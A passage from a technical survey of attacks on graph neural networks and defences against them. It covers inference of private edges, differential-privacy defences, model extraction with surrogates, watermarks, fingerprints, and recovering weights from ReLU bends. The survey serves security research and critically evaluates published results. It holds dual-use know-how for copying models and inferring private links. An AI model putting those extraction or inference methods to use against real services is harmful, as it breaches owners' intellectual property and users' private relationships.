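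That is surprising, because shared neighbours carry little information on such a noisy graph. At ε = 2.5, an average node in Cora has about 205 false neighbours and fewer than four real ones. Two unlinked nodes therefore share about 16 neighbours by chance, give or take four, and one real shared neighbour raises the expected count by less than one. Much of the improvement may come from making the graph sparse again, which lets each node's own features count for more. A comparison with a model trained without edges would help separate these effects.

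The guarantee also needs a small correction, because EdgeRefine sets the number of edges to keep as a fraction of the original number, which is itself private. If adding one edge changes how many edges the method keeps, an attacker who knows all the other edges can infer that edge from the size of the output. The owner can easily fix this by adding noise to the count. Using an extra 0.1 of ε for this noise would typically change the count by about ten.

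In a reconstruction test on Cora, the attack's relative error averaged 1.962. Making the same guess for every pair of nodes would give an error of roughly 1. This is encouraging for the defence, but an attack with a large total error can still rank real links above most unlinked pairs.

### Adding noise to each neighbourhood's sum

Noisy aggregation leaves the graph unchanged and adds noise inside the model. In each layer, the model scales every node's vector to length 1, applies the layer's weights, and combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. It then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the result. The best-known version is GAP, by Sajadmanesh and colleagues.

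Wu and colleagues, who proved the theorems about comparing embeddings on sparse and dense graphs, also derived a limit for this defence. For any pair of nodes and any attack,

$$\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} \ge 1 - \sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{C\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)}$$

FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of real links the attacker misses. L is the number of layers, and $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the most that layer l's weights can stretch a vector. C is 1 for a GCN and 4 for a GAT or for GraphSAGE with max-pooling. An attacker who guesses at random has a total error of 1.

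The proof first bounds the effect of one edge. Adding an edge between two nodes changes only the sums at those nodes, each by at most $\lVert W_l\rVert$ because the incoming vectors have length 1. With max-pooling the change can be twice as large, because the new neighbour's vector may point the opposite way. Squaring this factor of two gives C = 4. The noise makes the outputs with and without the edge overlap. The proof measures how far apart they remain, adds this up over the layers and converts the total into a minimum error.

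The table gives this minimum for a GCN whose weights have a stretch factor of 1 in every layer.

| Noise σ | One layer | Two layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The guarantee weakens with depth because every layer uses the private edges again, and each noised result gives the attacker more evidence. Adding noise at every layer makes the same guarantee hold against an attacker who sees all the hidden layers and the weights. But the theorem treats the weights as fixed, so it doesn't cover anything the model learned about the edges in training.

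The limit is also somewhat pessimistic. For two layers and σ = 1, a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives a minimum total error of 0.32, compared with 0.07 in the table. But even σ = 1 is a lot of noise. In a 128-entry embedding, the noise vector is about 11 times as long as the average it hides.

If the service draws new noise for each query, repeated queries weaken the guarantee just as extra layers do. For two layers and σ = 4, the minimum error falls from 0.66 after one answer to 0.16 after ten. The service can avoid this by storing and reusing each noised answer, but only while the graph and the features stay the same.

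Fu and colleagues found that GAP with ε = 7 reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 59.5% on Cora and from 81.8% to 67.6% on LastFM. They compare the Cora result to random guessing between two classes, but Cora has seven, so the model still did much better than chance. Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *GRID*, tested GAP on Cora and the chemical graph AIDS and saw accuracy drop to 60% only at ε = 1, a far stronger guarantee. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers build and train the model.

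Wu and colleagues found better trade-offs when they measured privacy by the success of the similarity attack. On Cora, some models with more than 1,024 entries per embedding kept accuracy above 70% while the attack's AUC fell below 0.6. But these models had learned very large weights, which made the signal large relative to the noise. The theorem's limit was practically zero, so it did not rule out a better attack.

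### Does edge privacy protect the shape of the graph?

Fu and colleagues argue that edge-level guarantees leave a graph's overall structure exposed. They protected GCNs with six edge-private methods, all with ε = 7, and tried to reconstruct 100-node pieces of the training graph. The attacker could send unlimited queries and knew all the features and the exact number of edges in each piece. It then labelled that many of the highest-ranked node pairs as edges.

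They measured leakage as the number of correctly inferred edges divided by the number of edges that appear in the real graph, the inferred graph or both. For example, 50% precision and 50% recall give 33% leakage. The table shows leakage and accuracy on Cora, in percent.

| Method | What it adds noise to | Leakage: comparing posteriors | Leakage: influence attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
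| None | | 28.1 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| EdgeRand | Each entry of the adjacency matrix | 25.5 | 96.2 | 74.0 |
| LapGraph | The same, then keeps the highest entries | 26.1 | 72.2 | 61.6 |
| Eclipse | A simplified version of the matrix | 18.6 | 29.5 | 72.5 |
| LPGNet | Each node's number of links to each cluster | 24.7 | 17.1 | 70.1 |
| PrivGraph | Counts of edges within and between communities | 2.9 | 13.4 | 43.9 |
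| GAP | The sum over each neighbourhood | 4.6 | 1.5 | 59.5 |

The influence attack's 96.2% against EdgeRand is roughly what the privacy guarantee allows at ε = 7. A connected piece of 100 nodes has at least 99 edges and at most 4,851 unlinked pairs. At that ε, EdgeRand adds only four or five false edges and probably deletes no real ones. An attacker who could read the noised graph directly would therefore get a leakage of about 92% or more.

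The definition also doesn't guarantee that larger structures stay hidden. If two graphs differ in k edges, applying the definition k times multiplies ε by k. A group of friends with 20 links between them has a combined ε of 20 even if each link has an ε of 1. The study therefore shows that ε = 7 offers little protection to dense parts of a graph, not that edge differential privacy failed. An owner who wants to hide communities needs a stronger guarantee, which would reduce accuracy further.

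GAP and EdgeRand leaked very different amounts at the same ε. This is possible because ε sets only an upper limit on leakage, and a method may leak less. The attack may also be a poor match for GAP's noise.

### Using attacks to audit a guarantee

An attack can expose a method that breaks its promise, for example because of a programming error. If the attack's true- and false-positive rates are known, then ε must be at least

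$$\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

This audit works for a private model and for a generator such as PrivGraph, which publishes a synthetic graph, but it needs a lot of data. If an auditor tests 500 cases with a link and 500 without, and the attack makes no mistakes, the false-positive and false-negative rates could each still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. The audit then shows only that ε is at least about 5.1, which is enough to disprove a promise of ε = 1 but not one of ε = 7.

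The auditor should also compare runs of the method with and without the same link. If the auditor compared linked pairs with unlinked pairs, even a model that never used the edges would appear to violate its guarantee of ε = 0, because linked nodes tend to be alike.

A failed attack reveals little about the strength of the guarantee. In the fake-node study, EdgeRand with ε = 6 reduced LinkTeller's AUC on CiteSeer to 0.50, but even with this much noise, anyone who could read the noised matrix directly would get an AUC of at least 0.99. LinkTeller must have failed for some other reason, perhaps because the model had learned little from its edges.

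### Noise fitted to the returned predictions

GRID changes only the model's outputs, adding noise to the posteriors of linked nodes until they are about as similar as those of nodes a few steps apart, usually three. If the noise made linked nodes' posteriors as different as possible, an attacker who knew of the defence could find links by looking for unusually different pairs. On Cora, the average cosine similarity between posteriors before the defence was 0.94 for linked nodes and 0.63 for unlinked ones.

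The noise must keep the winning class the same and leave a valid list of probabilities. Its size is also limited. In the main tests, the absolute changes to a posterior could total at most 0.4, enough to turn (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). GRID alters only a subset of nodes that includes at least one end of every link whose similarity needs reducing. On PubMed this was 3,201 of 19,717 nodes. The calculation took just under two hours, compared with about 12.5 hours for all nodes.

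Lou and colleagues report that, for a GCN on Cora, GRID reduced the AUC of the basic distance attack from 0.930 to 0.685. The AUC for an attacker with the features and part of the graph fell from 0.964 to 0.704. GRID also worked against influence attacks on a GAT, reducing LinkTeller's AUC on Cora from 0.836 to 0.610. Accuracy stayed the same because GRID did not change the predicted labels.

Those unchanged labels limit the protection, however, because an attacker can ignore the probabilities and check only whether two nodes have the same predicted class. The GCN was 84.8% accurate on Cora. If the classes were equal in size and the errors random, checking for matching labels would give an AUC of about 0.73, higher than both of the GCN results with GRID. The attacks in the experiment therefore did not make the best use of the model's answers.

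Lou and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about GRID, including the number of steps, and trained a classifier to treat pairs three steps apart as linked. The AUC on Cora rose from 0.704 to 0.793, with recall up from 69.3% to 76.3% and precision down from 69.7% to 59.8%. They interpret the lower precision as a sign of robustness, but the higher AUC means the attacker ranks pairs better overall and could choose a stricter threshold. The attacker also trained on deliberately wrong labels. A stronger test would let the attacker apply GRID to a shadow graph and train on the real links there. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that better informed attacks may exist and leave a mathematical guarantee to future work.

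### Adding fake nodes

NARGIS, the defence in the fake-node study, divides the graph into clusters and attaches one fake node to the centre of each. It adds 10 fake nodes to Cora and 60 to PubMed. Message passing spreads their influence through the clusters, and NARGIS learns features for them that make linked nodes' posteriors less similar without changing the predicted classes. To learn these features, it trains the GNN, trains a stand-in attacker on the GNN's outputs, and then adjusts the features to mislead that attacker.

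The results on GraphSAGE were uneven:

| Graph | Accuracy, before and after | AUC of posterior comparison, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.7%, 81.0% | 0.92, 0.86 |
| CiteSeer | 68.7%, 58.4% | 0.93, 0.75 |

On CiteSeer, the defence lowered accuracy by ten percentage points but barely reduced LinkTeller's AUC, from 0.99 to 0.97. This is expected because the real edges are still there, so a change to one person's features still reaches that person's friends.

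NARGIS trains its stand-in attacker only once, at the start, and the study excludes attackers who adapt, on the grounds that retraining the stand-in would weaken the defence. A real attacker can retrain, so the reported AUCs are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

### Training on a substitute graph

Fu and colleagues propose a defence called PGR, which replaces the private graph with one that uses none of its edges. PGR starts with only the nodes and adds edges one at a time, choosing each so that a model trained on the new graph will reproduce the original model's predictions. On CiteSeer, a model trained on a substitute graph with 30% as many edges as the original matched the original model's accuracy.

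For a GCN on Cora, PGR cut the leakage from the influence attack from 100% to 0.8% with no loss of accuracy. The largest accuracy loss in the main results was 0.87%, for GraphSAGE on Emory, though the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 0.1%. Comparing posteriors still worked to some extent. On a balanced sample from Cora, where guessing would get 50%, that attack classified 66.1% of pairs correctly, down from 84.9%. The new model reproduces the old one's predictions, so its predictions still reveal similarities between nodes.

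An attacker who knew about PGR inferred the substitute graph, ruled out its edges and then attacked again. Leakage rose by no more than 0.4 percentage points. But this attacker had little to gain, because even a substitute graph with as many edges as Cora would rule out only 0.14% of the possible pairs. The test doesn't cover an attacker who works backwards from the substitute edges to the private graph that would have led PGR to choose them.

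PGR alone can't satisfy edge differential privacy with δ = 0 for any ε, because the definition doesn't allow an attacker to learn with certainty whether two nodes are linked. Under PGR, an attacker who learns that two nodes are linked in the substitute graph knows that they aren't linked in the original. Fu and colleagues therefore also offer a version that builds the substitute from the outputs of an edge-private method.

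### Penalising dependence on the edges during training

MC-GPB, the defence in *Beyond Homophily*, changes the training objective to reward correct class predictions and penalise layer values that depend too strongly on the adjacency matrix. It also limits how much each layer depends on the one before and randomly drops edges during training, so that the model can't rely on any particular edge. A variant for heterophilic graphs, MC-GPB+, adds a penalty aimed at links between nodes of different classes.

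Zhou and colleagues tested these defences on nine graphs and four architectures. They report that the defences made both similarity attacks and their own attack, MC-GRA, less accurate while largely preserving classification accuracy. MC-GRA is a demanding test because the attacker has the protected model's weights, but it was not designed around the penalty. The penalty relies on an estimate of dependence, and a different attack might use patterns that the estimate misses.

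Their theorem on unavoidable leakage also limits what such training can achieve. The penalty can remove information about the edges that isn't needed to predict the classes, but any further gain in privacy reduces accuracy.

### Keeping edges in secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that other programs on the machine can't read. Intel's version is Software Guard Extensions (SGX). An owner could keep the adjacency matrix in an enclave, run message passing there and run the rest of the model outside. Fu and colleagues describe a related design for recommendation systems, by Han and colleagues, that combines SGX with differential privacy to extend the part of the graph that each participant holds.

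A hardware enclave protects the edges from a cloud provider or anyone who has the device that runs the model. It doesn't protect them from a customer who sends queries, because it computes the same answers as an ordinary processor. If the enclave passes hidden layers to the unprotected part of the machine, whoever controls that machine sees more than the customer does. An owner who also wants protection from customers has to add noise before the answers leave the enclave, and that noise reduces accuracy as much as it would without the enclave.

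## Experiments that copy a graph neural network and try to prevent it

Hiding a graph's edges doesn't stop an attacker from copying the graph neural network, because the attacker can train a surrogate on the model's outputs. With a good surrogate, the attacker can stop paying for queries or sell a competing service.

### Training a surrogate

The attacker chooses some nodes or graphs, queries the target about them and trains a new GNN on the recorded answers, which take the place of true labels. If the service returns posteriors, a common training objective is to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all queries:

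$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{s_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the target's probability for class i and $s_i$ is the surrogate's. For a target posterior of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a surrogate posterior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the divergence is 0.085, and training moves the surrogate's 0.5 towards 0.7. If the service returns only the label "class 1", training moves the 0.5 towards 1 instead.

According to Zhao and colleagues, DeFazio and Ramesh reported in 2019 that a copy of a graph neural network could agree with its target on up to about 80% of nodes in Cora and PubMed. In 2022, Bang Wu and colleagues classified these attacks by whether the attacker has features, edges or a shadow graph. Their own attacks reached 79% to 90% fidelity on Cora.

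An attacker who doesn't know the graph's edges can create substitutes, for example by linking each node to the nodes with the most similar features. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) credits this approach to Shen and colleagues. An attacker who lacks some nodes' features can estimate them from neighbouring nodes. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted average of the features of nodes one and two steps away, which assumes that nearby nodes have similar features.

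An attacker with no real data can generate artificial graphs and submit them. This works only if the service accepts graphs from its users and the attacker knows the feature format.

### How close the copies get

*GraphIP-Bench*, the 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests twelve attacks on ten graphs under one protocol. Six of the attacks, MEA0 to MEA5, come from the 2022 taxonomy, and three, DFEA_I to DFEA_III, use artificial graphs. The default target is a GCN with only 16 values per node in its hidden layer. The full query budget on Computers, a graph of products bought together, is 13,752 queries, equal to the number of nodes in the graph.

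The table shows fidelity in percent for attackers who have both features and edges. The CEGA attack favours well-connected nodes for which the model's predictions are uncertain. OGBN-Arxiv is a citation graph with 169,343 nodes and 40 classes. RomanEmpire is a heterophilic graph built from the text of a Wikipedia article.

| Graph | Attack | 5% of budget | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
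| PubMed | MEA0 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| PubMed | CEGA | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | MEA5 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| RomanEmpire | MEA5 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.4 |

Fidelity mostly levels off between a quarter and a half of the full budget. At the full budget, five of the six MEA attacks score between 77.1% and 77.3% on OGBN-Arxiv, presumably because they have all queried every available node. Choosing queries well therefore matters mainly when the budget is small.

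The strongest attacks pass 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs at medium budgets. On OGBN-Arxiv they reach about 75% to 82%, and on RomanEmpire the best attack that uses real data reaches 77%. One attack that uses artificial graphs reaches 80.8% there with a quarter of the budget.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that heterophilic graphs are systematically harder to copy, but they tested only two, RomanEmpire and AmazonRatings. The strongest attacks reached at least 93% on AmazonRatings. RomanEmpire was harder to copy, but it also has 18 classes, compared with five for AmazonRatings, so its difficulty may have little to do with heterophily.

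The AmazonRatings result is also the clearest evidence that these surrogates copy the target rather than just learn the same task. The target is right on only 41.7% of nodes, so a surrogate that agrees with it on 94% must reproduce its mistakes on at least 52% of all nodes. On CoauthorPhysics, where the target is 89% accurate, high fidelity is weaker evidence of copying, because any two models with that accuracy agree on at least 78% of nodes.

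Most attacks are also fast. On one A100 graphics processor, at the full budget, ten of the twelve took less than seven minutes on each of the seven graphs for which Zhao and colleagues report times. The slowest, which trains an extra model to predict edges, took between 90 minutes and 16 hours.

Missing data made surprisingly little difference. The table gives fidelity in percent, averaged over the seven homophilic graphs in the original protocol and all five budgets.

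| What the attacker has | MEA0 | DFEA_III |
|---|---|---|
| Features and edges | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| Features only | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Edges only | 85.2 | 89.7 |
| Neither | 19.6 | 89.7 |

MEA0 needs the target model's outputs for real nodes, but it can use them with only the node features or only the edges. DFEA_III generates its own queries, so it works just as well without real data.

Some of these results call for caution. On the three graphs that Zhao and colleagues added later, including OGBN-Arxiv and RomanEmpire, the MEA attacks did about as well with no real data as with all of it, so the restriction on real data probably had no effect there. The attacks with artificial graphs used the same queries at every budget on those graphs, so their good results at small budgets don't show that they need few queries. One of these attacks, DFEA_II, failed completely on Computers in six of ten runs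 at the full budget, producing a surrogate that gave every node the same class.

### Copying a graph foundation model

A graph foundation model learns from many graphs and can classify nodes in graphs it has never processed. Xu and colleagues attacked GraphCLIP, which has about 128 million trainable weights. Its graph encoder turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning". GraphCLIP then predicts the class whose embedding is most similar to the node's.

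GraphCLIP's owner trained the graph encoder on private pairs of graphs and written summaries. The text encoder is public, so an attacker needs to copy only the graph encoder. Xu and colleagues queried it with public graphs and trained smaller encoders to minimise the squared distance between their embeddings and the ones it returned. They report that this took about 0.07% of the original training time.

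They also prove that the method carries over to new graphs if the surrogate's embeddings are within ε of the target's on every queried node, and every new node's embedding is within ε of a queried node's in both models. The two models' embeddings of a new node then differ by less than 3ε, so the surrogate chooses the same class as the target unless two classes have almost equal scores.

The table averages their results over seven test graphs. The first surrogate belongs to the same architecture family as the target.

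| Model | Weights, millions | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: graph transformer, 12 layers | 128.0 | | 62.4% |
| Surrogate: smaller graph transformer | 11.1 | 85.8% | 58.1% |
| Surrogate: GAT | 2.9 | 83.0% | 62.0% |
| Surrogate: GCN | 1.0 | 80.2% | 61.8% |

These fidelities show that the embeddings are often too far apart for the theorem to guarantee the same answer. But a GCN with less than 1% as many weights as the target is nearly as accurate. The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy gap of 0.0015, while the results imply a gap of about 0.004 for the most accurate surrogate.

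How well the surrogate matches the target on a new graph depends on the queries used to train it. A GCN trained only on answers about a social network matched the target on 93.3% of nodes in another social network, Instagram, but on only 36.5% in Cora. The attack also needs embeddings, so a service that returns only labels would block this version of it.

### Why a good copy reveals little about the architecture

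The foundation-model results show that an attacker can get a useful copy without knowing how the target works. *GraphIP-Bench* reached the same conclusion for small GNNs. Using a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's reduced fidelity but didn't prevent copying.

An attacker who trained several surrogates and chose the type that fit best would have identified GraphCLIP's architecture family on five of the seven graphs, once by less than half a percentage point. On the other two, the attacker would have wrongly chosen GAT. The comparison favours the right answer, because the surrogate from GraphCLIP's own family was also the largest.

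Different architectures can give identical outputs. Suppose a GNN averages over neighbours, applies weights $W_1$, averages again and applies weights $W_2$, with no nonlinear function in between. Another GNN that averages twice and then applies the single weight matrix $W_1W_2$ has one fewer weight layer but gives the same output for every query. Nonlinear functions usually prevent such exact matches, but two networks can still agree on nearly all ordinary inputs. Finding the actual layers and weights requires algorithms that look for subtler patterns in the outputs.

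### Services that explain their answers

Some services also return an explanation, often a score for how much each node contributed to the prediction. A chemist, for example, could see which atoms made a model classify a molecule as toxic. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores in two ways to train a surrogate.

One aim of the EGSteal attack is to make the surrogate rank the nodes in the same order of importance as the target does. It compares ranks rather than scores because different explanation methods produce scores on different scales. A ranking can contain far more information than a label. A molecule with 20 atoms has about $2^{61}$ possible rankings, so one ranking could carry up to about 61 bits, while a label with two classes carries at most one.

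The second is to create extra training examples without further queries. EGSteal removes some of the nodes with the lowest importance scores, or changes their edges, and assumes that the target would still give the same answer. This assumption can fail, because a low-scoring node may still matter and the explanation itself may be inaccurate. The surrogate would then learn from wrong labels. Ma and colleagues report that EGSteal had advantages over conventional attacks on molecular graphs.

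### Noise, rounding and misdirection

An owner can make a model's answers less useful for training a surrogate, but customers may also find them less useful. *GraphIP-Bench* tests seven such defences. The table gives the protected model's accuracy on Cora, where the unprotected model scores 79.4%, and the fidelity of the best surrogate at a quarter of the full budget. The middle column gives the largest accuracy loss on any of the ten graphs except Computers.

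| Defence | Accuracy on Cora | Largest loss, points | Best surrogate's fidelity on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise on the logits | 79.4% | 1.0 | 92.3% |
| Stronger noise on the logits | 79.2% | 2.2 | 89.7% |
| Rounding scores to two bits | 73.3% | 13.9 | 86.8% |
| Returning only the label | 79.6% | 0.1 | 92.9% |
| Gradient redirection: changing answers to mislead training | 79.8% | 23.5 | 92.9% |
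| PRADA: detecting suspicious query patterns | 40.2% | 39.2 | 54.5% |
| Adaptive misinformation: wrong answers to suspicious queries | 41.0% | 43.8 | 62.0% |

The defences that leave accuracy almost unchanged on Cora barely hinder copying. Hiding the scores has no visible benefit because the labels alone are enough to train a surrogate. Rounding them to two bits helps slightly, but each score can then take only four values, so the leading classes can tie and the service may return the wrong one.

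Computers, a product graph, is left out because its results were too unstable. Returning only the label cannot change accuracy, yet on Computers the model protected this way scored 34.8% and the unprotected one 44.6%. The difference must come from random variation between training runs, which may also explain part of the 23.5-point loss under gradient redirection on Photo, another product graph.

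PRADA and adaptive misinformation appear to prevent copying, but the fidelity figures aren't enough to show that they do. Fidelity means agreement with the protected model, including its deliberately wrong answers. In the benchmark's check on Cora, adaptive misinformation left 48.5% of answers unchanged. If that share held for the test nodes, a perfect copy of the unprotected model would have a fidelity of only 48.5%. Most surrogates scored higher. PRADA left 43.0% of answers unchanged, and the surrogates scored between 30% and 55%. A better test would be whether the surrogates predict the true classes.

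The harm to customers is much clearer. Adaptive misinformation reduced accuracy by 8 to 44 points, depending on the graph. PRADA had almost no effect on accuracy on five of the ten graphs, but reduced it by 39 points on Cora and 23 on RomanEmpire, where it misclassified many ordinary queries as attacks.

### Model reprogramming

Wen and colleagues try to mislead attackers while leaving ordinary customers' answers alone. Their defence, GraphRP, is for models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. It keeps the trained weights fixed and adds a learned vector to the node values in each layer:

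$$\tilde H^{(l)} = H^{(l)} + \alpha(G)\,\lambda\tanh(\delta^{(l)})$$

Here $\delta^{(l)}$ is the learned vector, λ limits its size, and $\alpha(G)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the submitted graph's structure, including how many neighbours its nodes have and how often those neighbours are linked to each other. Its value is close to 0 when the structure resembles that of the training graphs, so the answer hardly changes. As its value rises for less similar graphs, the added vectors distort the answer.

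Wen and colleagues measure how often the surrogate predicts the true class, which avoids the problem with fidelity. The table shows results for the strongest of three surrogate architectures on the unprotected model.

| Dataset | Surrogate's accuracy, before and after | Protected model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, molecules | 93.4%, 78.2% | 94.5%, 93.2% |
| ENZYMES, proteins | 68.5%, 57.5% | 66.3%, 64.7% |
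| NCI1, molecules | 82.0%, 68.2% | 84.5%, 81.6% |

This is a much better trade-off than that of the other defences, although the three-point loss on NCI1 is larger than the "less than 2%" in the paper's text. GraphRP also beat five earlier defences in these tests, and increasing the query budget tenfold on NCI1 didn't help the attacker.

The main weakness is the assumption that attackers submit unusual graphs. A competitor who is also a customer may have thousands of ordinary molecules, and the gate should let those through. Wen and colleagues tested an attacker who mixed 10% private training data into the queries. On MUTAG, this raised the accuracy of one surrogate from 60.3% to 63.6%, compared with 81.7% for the same attack on an unprotected model. They also trained a generator to imitate the structure of benign graphs, which raised the surrogate's accuracy only to 61.5%. Neither test covers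 an attacker who draws all queries from the same source as the customers.

Their theorem has a related limit. It gives a minimum for how much worse the surrogate's loss must be than the target's on ordinary graphs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,\alpha(G)^2\,\tilde\delta^{\top} I_h(G)\,\tilde\delta\right] - 2M\cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

The first term is an average over the attacker's queries, and it grows with the gate and with $I_h$, which measures how strongly the model's output reacts to the added vector $\tilde\delta$. M is the largest possible loss, and TV measures how much the distribution of the attacker's queries differs from that of ordinary ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Queries that are very different from ordinary ones open the gate, but they also make the subtracted term so large that the minimum is probably below zero. Very similar queries shrink that term but leave the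 gate nearly shut.

### Watermarks

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to train the model with a watermark, which is a secret behaviour such as giving a chosen answer for an unusual graph. The owner later queries a suspected copy with the secret inputs and checks whether it gives the expected answers.

*GraphIP-Bench* tested four watermarks on models trained on the Computers dataset and then on surrogates of those models. The table shows how often each watermark's check succeeded.

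| Watermark | On the protected model | On the surrogates | Surrogates' median fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0% | 84.3% |

A surrogate learns from the target's answers to the attacker's queries, which usually don't include the secret inputs, so it can match the target on most ordinary nodes without learning the watermark. The Computers dataset has ten classes, so success rates of 10.0% and 14.7% are close to random guessing.

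BackdoorWM does better, but it isn't reliable. It averaged about 33% on Cora, and on RomanEmpire it never exceeded 5.9% across nine combinations of query budget and answer format. The spread of the Cora results suggests that each surrogate either passed or failed the check completely.

The result for SurviveWM, which its designers intended to survive copying, is harder to interpret. In a separate test of the defences, its watermark check succeeded only 11.1% of the time on the protected Computers model itself. If that figure is right, the protected model had almost no watermark for the surrogate to copy.

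### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses behaviour that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change its training. *COPYCOP* (Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, 2026) looks for stationary points, which are inputs where a small change to a node's features in a certain direction leaves the node's embedding almost unchanged. A thief can disguise a surrogate by rotating or rescaling its embeddings, but if a change to the input didn't affect an embedding before the disguise, it won't affect it afterwards.

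As a simple example, suppose the original model computes (x − 2)², a disguised copy computes 5(x − 2)² + 1, and an independent model computes (x − 2.5)². The original is flat at x = 2. The table shows how much each output changes when x rises by 0.1 from that point and from a point where the original is not flat.

| Model | From x = 2 | From x = 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
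| Disguised copy | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.02 |
| Independent model | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

COPYCOP computes a similar ratio from many points, after dividing each change by the length of the embedding. A ratio below a threshold indicates a copy. The owner can set the threshold by training some independent models. Between 20 and 40 stationary points are usually enough, and the owner can replace any that leak with new ones.

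COPYCOP's AUC for separating copies from independent models, averaged over 14 datasets, ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across five GNN architectures. PreGIP, a recent watermark, averaged between 0.65 and 0.85. COPYCOP did worse in some cases, with an AUC of 0.64 for GraphSAGE on two datasets. An owner who wants to accuse a competitor also needs a very low rate of false accusations, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee.

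Rotating, rescaling or widening the embeddings never changed COPYCOP's results. Replacing each entry with its exponential changed the results in 9% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the architecture. An older fingerprint, GrOVe, can't compare embeddings of different widths, and Nandakumar and Chakrabarti count those cases as complete failures. When those cases are excluded, GrOVe was more stable than COPYCOP for GCNs. Its results changed in 0.6% of comparisons on average, compared with 4.6% for COPYCOP.

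COPYCOP also needs the suspected service to return embeddings. If the service returns only labels, a small change in the input will usually leave the label unchanged, at stationary points and ordinary ones alike. Random noise could also hide the fingerprint, because it would make the output vary even at stationary points. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that noise would make a stolen model less useful and that the thief wouldn't know how much to add. They tested further training and deleting weights, and detection still worked with up to 40% of the weights deleted, but neither test shows how much fresh noise in each answer the method can tolerate.

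## Algorithms that recover a network's exact architecture and weights

A surrogate model can match a network's outputs without revealing the network's design. An attacker can make a statistical guess at the design by comparing the network's outputs with those of many networks the attacker has trained. For some kinds of network, the attacker can also calculate the layers and weights exactly.

### Guessing the design from other networks

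*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) trained a network to predict 12 properties of a handwritten-digit classifier, including its number of layers, activation function and training algorithm, from its outputs on 100 images. The training data came from 5,000 of 11,282 classifiers that differed in these properties. The table shows the network's accuracy on 1,000 classifiers not used in training, averaged over the 12 properties.

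| What the unknown classifier returned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 34.9% |
| The most likely digit | 39.5% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| The full posterior | 73.4% |
| Full scores, for 100 images designed to reveal the properties | 80.1% |

The most likely digit reveals little because accurate classifiers nearly all agree on it. They differ more in how they rank the wrong digits.

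The method does not recover weights, and it can choose only among the options in its training set. If every training network has two, three or four convolutional layers, it will predict one of those numbers for a network with five. Oh and colleagues also trained their predictor on shallower networks and tested it on deeper ones. They left the number of layers out of the score because the predictor could not get it right. On the other properties, it kept 81% of its advantage over guessing. A similar predictor, which also does not recover weights, was 90.4% accurate at identifying which of five well-known families an image classifier belonged to, but it was trained and tested on only 19 classifiers in total.

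### Bends in a network with one input

Because ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, a plot of a ReLU neuron's output is straight except for a bend where its input rises above 0 and the neuron switches on. Networks of such neurons are piecewise linear, meaning that their outputs consist of straight pieces joined at bends. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$$

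An attacker who doesn't know this formula can query the whole numbers from 0 to 6 and compute the second difference, $f(x+1)+f(x-1)-2f(x)$, which is zero wherever the function is straight.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Second difference | | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | |

The bends at 1 and 4 reveal two neurons. The slope rises from 0 to 2 and then to 5, and the jumps of 2 and 3 are the neurons' strengths.

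Bends rarely fall on whole numbers, so the attacker has to search for them. The attacker can measure the slope at both ends of an interval and extend the two lines until they meet. In this example the lines are y = 0 and y = 5x − 14, which meet at x = 2.8. If the interval held only one bend, the model would return 0 there. It returns 3.6, so the attacker splits the interval and searches each half.

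The jumps don't show which way each neuron faces. The neuron 2·ReLU(1 − x), which is active to the left of 1, has the same bend as 2·ReLU(x − 1). The slopes settle the question:

| Neuron at 1 is active to the | Neuron at 4 is active to the | Slope below 1 | Slope from 1 to 4 | Slope above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | 2 | 5 |
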